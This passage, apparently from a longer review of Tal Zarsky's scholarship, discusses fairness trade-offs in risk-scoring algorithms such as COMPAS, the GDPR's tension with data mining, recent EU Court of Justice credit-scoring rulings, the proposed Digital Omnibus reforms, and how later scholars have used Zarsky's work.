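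Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate this with the *Blueprint*'s first example of discrimination, a lender that offered worse terms to graduates of a historically Black university. The underlying study used three invented applicants who differed only in whether they had studied at Howard, New Mexico State or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky object that New York University's students have much higher entrance scores and different job prospects, so the gap might not be about race. They raise two questions that the *Blueprint* doesn't address, whether the lender should ignore the university even if that makes its predictions worse, and how much extra interest other borrowers should pay as a result.

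Their own guide is a checklist for companies' AI ethics officers. Its first question is whether to judge people individually at all. A lottery or a queue may be better when little separates the candidates, or when the available measures of merit are poor. If the company needs to tell people apart, it should look for five forms of unfairness: inaccuracy, bias, disproportion (as in the billiard-hall case), openness to gaming, and opacity.

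Bias takes up most of the article because the word covers several different problems. A model's errors may be worse for one group. Its scores may be equally accurate for every group, but the people using them may treat one group worse. Or the model may predict the wrong thing. One hospital tool used past spending as a proxy for illness, and underestimated how sick Black patients were because they had more often gone without treatment, partly for financial reasons. Disparate impact can also occur without any of these faults, and that is the kind Bambauer and Zarsky are most reluctant to correct for.

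### Why the error rates can't all match

Even a developer who cares only about bias has to choose between measures of it. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In Group 1, 400 people would reoffend if released, and in Group 2, 200 would. A tool treats the groups identically on two measures, because in each group it flags 75% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend.

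| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Would not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/800 = 12.5% |

Yet someone in Group 1 who would not reoffend is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as someone like him in Group 2. The algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that would reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false-positive rate is then

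*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The part of the formula before the last multiplication sign equals 0.5 in both groups, so only *p* can make their false-positive rates differ. If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups and the tool wrongly flags anyone, the false-positive rates can match only when the groups reoffend at the same rate. The court could force them to match by flagging another 167 harmless people in Group 2, which would help nobody in Group 1. Or it could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone in Group 1, but it would then miss more of the reoffenders there.

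A dispute of this kind broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a middling or high score. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested.

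Bambauer and Zarsky think much of the harm in ProPublica's scenario comes from the choice to detain so many people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Black defendants were much more likely than white ones to score between 5 and 7, where most people do not reoffend. A court could release people who score up to 4, set bail for a 5 or 6, order electronic monitoring for a 7 or 8, and detain only those who score 9 or 10. Most of the false positives would then avoid detention. This is sensible, but it treats bail as milder than it is, since a defendant who can't pay stays in jail.

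As with the parole software, the problem is that the data record rearrests instead of crimes. If the police arrest people more readily in one group's neighbourhoods, part of the difference in *p* is due to policing. Bambauer and Zarsky accept this, but think arrests and convictions are usually the best measures available. They tell developers to account for the flaw when making other trade-offs, but don't explain how.

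### What judges do with the scores

The alternative to all three tools is a judge who decides without a score. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that studies comparing algorithms with people tend to find that the algorithms reduce bias, often while improving accuracy. In one study of consumer lending, a model that predicted long-run profits would have earned more than the human loan examiners and eliminated their bias. In another, a model for choosing company directors picked more women, and its choices performed better than the directors the boards chose.

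The evidence they cite on courts is more mixed than their summary of it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied a law that required judges to consider risk scores before trial. Fewer defendants were jailed at first, but the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits, and she found no promising reduction in the racial gap. She and the economist Jennifer Doleac also found that when judges departed from the scores in sentencing, they were harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score. A model that beats judges in a simulation may achieve much less when judges are free to ignore it, so the useful comparison for a court is how its judges decide with and without the score.

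### Who decides what is fair enough?

Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that unless the law has ranked the forms of fairness, almost any conscientious and well-considered ranking is "fair enough". The court could choose A, B or C, as long as it understood what it was giving up and recorded its reasons. They add that the tool must not be needlessly bad in any respect. Trade-offs become unavoidable only once the developer has made every improvement that makes nothing else worse, which economists call reaching the Pareto frontier.

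It is unclear how many real systems have reached that point. The hospital tool hadn't, because a better measure of illness could have made it both more accurate and less biased. The lending study suggests something similar. In the tax-audit simulations, the size of the racial gap depended on which kind of accuracy the IRS pursued. Findings like these are evidence against any general rule that making a system fairer must make it less accurate. They don't affect the algebraic result, which concerns a conflict between measures of fairness and holds for any imperfect tool. But they do suggest that a developer who blames a trade-off for its system's bias should have to show that the trade-off exists.

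Bambauer and Zarsky worry more about critics who attack a system without asking whether its flaw is easy to fix. Outsiders often can't tell, because the company has the model and the data. The article's best answer is a legal sandbox, in which companies get protection from lawsuits in exchange for "radical transparency". Utah already runs a somewhat similar programme. Without that transparency, a regulator has to trust the company's claim that it weighed the options carefully.

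A company can also be careful and still favour itself. A lender bears the loss when a borrower defaults, but when it rejects someone who would have repaid, that person bears most of the harm. Interests conflict more sharply in pretrial decisions, where Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a false alarm hurts the defendant, while a missed warning in a domestic-violence case may hurt his partner. Neither the defendant nor his partner has any say in how a software vendor balances these risks.

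Bambauer and Zarsky agree that defining a fair algorithm is mainly a task for policy, but they leave it to companies because they expect lawmakers to keep avoiding it. That expectation may be realistic for many commercial products, but it is a poor reason for a court to accept a vendor's priorities, since the court or the legislature can set its own before buying anything. Either could decide which errors matter most and how large a gap between groups is acceptable, then ask vendors to show how close they can get to meeting those requirements.

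## How has the work figured in privacy and data-protection debates?

Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, argues that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fails to deal with large-scale data mining, which he calls Big Data analysis, and that this will leave Europeans worse off without necessarily giving them more privacy. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It covers almost anything that a company or public body does with information about an identifiable person. Zarsky's criticism of the GDPR is harsher than the complaint he and Bambauer made eight years later, that lawmakers leave hard choices to companies.

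### Four rules and a bank's old loan records

Zarsky examines four concepts in the GDPR and finds all of them at odds with the kind of data mining a European bank might do with its old loan records. Suppose the bank collected the records over fifteen years to decide on applications and track repayments. It now wants to search them for unnoticed patterns, build a new model of who defaults, and use it to score applicants.

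Purpose specification requires a bank to say, when it collects personal data, what it will use the data for. It can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. But people mine data to find patterns they didn't anticipate, so the bank couldn't have told a borrower fifteen years ago how it would use her records today.

Data minimisation limits the bank to the data it needs for its stated purpose, and a related rule limits how long it can keep them. But the bank can't tell which details predict default until it has analysed them. Paal (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, reaches a conclusion close to Zarsky's and adds that the two problems are connected, because it makes little sense to ask which data are necessary for a purpose the bank can't yet name.

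Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A bank may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant can usually give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Other articles entitle her to meaningful information about the logic involved. Human review uses up some of the time and money that automation saves, and a duty to explain makes it harder to use accurate models that nobody can understand.

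The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. But a bank that never asks about religion can still see from its payment records who donates to a church. If the prohibition covers everything that could reveal a sensitive trait, it may cover much of the bank's database, but if it doesn't, the bank can use proxies to get round it. The prohibition can also hinder fairness, because a bank with no data on ethnicity can't easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The researchers who studied American tax audits had the same difficulty.

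Zarsky expects one of two results. Many of the GDPR's provisions may quickly become irrelevant, or they may push companies into inefficient data mining, which would stall innovation in Europe and deprive its citizens of the benefits. A bank, for example, would either go ahead with its data mining and hope that no regulator asked, or settle for a worse model and turn away some people who would have repaid their loans. The two predictions cover almost every outcome except the GDPR working well, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

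### Did the GDPR leave more room than Zarsky thought?

Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, had already studied the agreed text and found that it left a way to reuse data on a large scale. Padova had been secretary general of the French data protection authority. The GDPR presumes that further use for "statistical purposes" is compatible with the original purpose, and it lets organisations keep data longer for such use. It doesn't define the term narrowly, so Mayer-Schönberger and Padova thought private companies could rely on it for commercial work. They believed lawmakers had left this opening deliberately.

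The bank would have to follow safeguards set by its own country. One likely safeguard is pseudonymisation, which means removing names and other direct identifiers so that nobody can link a record to a person without additional information. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova warned that letting each country set its own safeguards could produce some two dozen different national regimes, which large established companies could handle more easily than start-ups.

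The exception doesn't cover using statistics to make decisions about particular people. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova give the example of a company that can use its records to predict what percentage of customers will leave, but not to identify the likely leavers and offer them special deals. The bank could therefore forecast how many of its loans will fail next year, but it couldn't use this exception to refuse anyone a loan. Zarsky has been concerned with how patterns are applied to individuals since 2003, so much of his complaint still applies.

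In a study for the European Parliament, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, Sartor (2020) responds to Zarsky more directly, citing him for the view that the GDPR and Big Data are incompatible and rejecting it. Sartor distinguishes between training the bank's model and applying it. During training, one borrower's record makes almost no difference to the result, and the borrower is hardly affected, apart from the risk that the data is misused. When the bank applies the model to a new applicant, it creates new personal data about her, her estimated risk of default, and the GDPR's protections should apply to that data. Zarsky had drawn a similar distinction in 2003 between existing customers and strangers.

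On this reading, the bank could often reuse its records for training if the new purpose is close enough to the old one, borrowers could reasonably expect it, and the bank adopts safeguards. Minimisation might require the bank to make the records harder to link to people, but not necessarily to use fewer. Sartor also reports that, according to EU data protection regulators, people can correct a prediction by supplying facts that support a more specific one. For example, a top student at a university whose students usually have weaker skills could object to being judged by the average. Such a right could have helped Zarsky's Ms. Gray, who took trips to the Himalayas.

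Sartor shows that authorities can interpret the GDPR in a way that permits a good deal of data mining, but gives less reason to think they will. Sartor admits that the text is full of vague standards, which, combined with heavy fines, may keep small companies from trying anything new. Zarsky feared something similar. But Sartor wants regulators to fix this with detailed guidance and sees no need for major changes to the law, while Paal would consider a separate legal basis for AI.

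### How much data does a model need?

The conflict over minimisation would matter less if the bank could do nearly as well with less data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), by the computer scientist Biega and the lawyer Finck, reviews evidence that companies often could. Krause and Horvitz found that each additional kind of information about users improved personalised search less than the one before. Other researchers have found diminishing returns in translation, speech recognition, image recognition and product recommendations.

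Some methods keep the same amount of data but make it less revealing. In simulations, Biega and colleagues shuffled search queries and product ratings between users' profiles and still got good personalised results under certain conditions. Shanmugam and colleagues developed a way to predict how much more data would improve a model, so that a company can stop collecting when the improvement becomes too small. Engineers already discard uninformative variables and anomalous records because this can improve a model.

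Most of this evidence concerns search engines and recommendations, where a slightly worse result does little harm. A bank with millions of loans might make a lot of money from a small improvement. Average accuracy can also hide larger losses for some people. Biega and Finck report that limiting data affects some users and demographic groups more than others, and that removing sensitive traits makes it harder to check a system for bias. Minimisation may therefore conflict with fairness even where it barely reduces average accuracy.

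Biega and Finck are less impressed by the duty to specify a purpose. Regulators think "improving user experience" is too vague, but a video service that promised "personalized video recommendations" would probably satisfy them, so companies can largely meet the duty through careful drafting. The ban on incompatible reuse is a much stronger constraint. A shop that collects an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location. Regulators sometimes enforce these rules. In 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank that was still processing a customer's data sixteen years after their business relationship had ended. But Biega and Finck consider enforcement insufficient, and they note that outsiders have almost no way to check whether companies do what their privacy policies promise. This gives some support to Zarsky's prediction that the purpose and minimisation principles would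 become irrelevant, though the cause may be weak enforcement rather than a flaw in the principles.

In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, expected the GDPR to restrain some business models that depend heavily on data and to favour companies that use data in-house. This suggests that the bank with its own loan records would be less restricted than a data broker.

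### Credit scores at the EU Court of Justice

The rule on automated decisions has turned out to matter. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

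The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left unprotected, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the exceptions.

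Lenders can avoid the ruling if bank staff give real weight to other information, because the score then no longer determines the outcome. Staff might give the application a proper second review, or an employee might approve whatever the computer recommends and be described as a decision-maker. Which happens depends largely on how closely regulators examine what the staff actually do.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets,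 it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austria could not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

Paal had argued the opposite, that companies using complex AI should only have to give general information about how it works. The Court's solution is closer to what Zarsky recommended in 2013, in that the person affected gets reasons she can follow while an official body may see more. Nothing suggests that the Court took the idea from him.

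The judgment also makes the conflict with data mining less severe than it looks. A bank can rerun its model with altered inputs to see how the score changes, which doesn't require an interpretable model. Applicants do learn what to change, which may worry a lender who fears gaming. Neither judgment shows whether European lenders now predict less accurately or lend less than they otherwise would, the subject of Zarsky's second forecast.

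### Will the EU change the rules?

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed a package in November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other laws to make compliance cheaper, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. Among other things, the package would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests, instead of people's consent, when they train AI on personal data. It would also clarify that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help banks that score loan applicants.

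The EU member states' governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that they would make AI training easier but keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. They would also add standards for pseudonymisation.

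In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) sees a position that often makes data easier to use at the expense of data protection. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners had already attacked the plan as a blanket permission for AI training. In November, a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page describes the study and mentions Uber drivers who used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work.

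Parliament still has to agree its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split. The GDPR therefore remains unchanged, and nobody can yet say which changes will survive.

The proposal gives Zarsky some support, since the Commission now accepts that parts of the GDPR fit badly with AI. But it also counts against his prediction that the provisions would quickly become irrelevant, because companies would have little reason to want relief from rules they could safely ignore.

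### Who has used Zarsky's work?

By June 2026, *Incompatible* had 5,118 downloads and 14,719 abstract views on SSRN, a repository for academic papers. These figures indicate interest but don't measure citations or agreement. *Situating Data Science in the Wake of the GDPR* (Greene, 2019), a master's thesis from Taiwan, gives a subsection to "Zarsky's Three Prognoses" and discusses the same four concepts as technical problems for data scientists. This is modest evidence, but it shows someone outside law using the article to organise a subject.

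Better evidence comes from scholars who have built on Zarsky's distinctions. De Laat adopted his list of audiences for disclosure, and Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses several of his concepts to argue about political legitimacy. Danaher defines "algocracy" as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. A tax authority that lets software choose whom to audit would be a mild case.

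Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, it seems those people should be in charge. Danaher points out that the same reasoning favours algorithms that do this better than people. But he thinks legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand and contribute to the decisions that coerce them, and an opaque system prevents this even when its results are good. He doubts that we can resist such systems without losing real benefits, or find a satisfactory way to live with them.

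Danaher relies on Zarsky for the distinction between interpretable and non-interpretable systems, which matters to the argument because a human supervisor who can overrule the tax software offers little protection if she can't understand why it chose a particular taxpayer. Danaher also takes from Zarsky the difference between searching for a pattern chosen in advance and letting the software find one, along with a definition of data mining that was already standard in computer science. The theory of legitimacy and the pessimistic conclusion don't come from Zarsky, and Danaher complains that writers on opacity too often treat it as a privacy problem.

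Among official documents, Zarsky's influence is clearest in a study that the European Parliament commissioned from Sartor, who disagrees with him. The study shows that by 2020 Zarsky's article had become a standard reference for the incompatibility view, at least for specialists advising Parliament. It carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent Parliament's official position. The two credit-scoring judgments are a poor guide to his influence, because the Court of Justice rarely cites academic work.

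Showing that Zarsky changed a rule would be harder still, because others made similar arguments before him. Biega and Finck quote Koops, who asked in 2014 how anyone could look at the world and claim that data minimisation exists. They also quote a 2015 article in which Padova and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for companies to be free to process data without a predetermined purpose. Moerel and Prins wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. A legislative report or an official explanation of a new rule that relied on Zarsky's reasoning would be good evidence of an effect. No such document has turned up, though one may exist.
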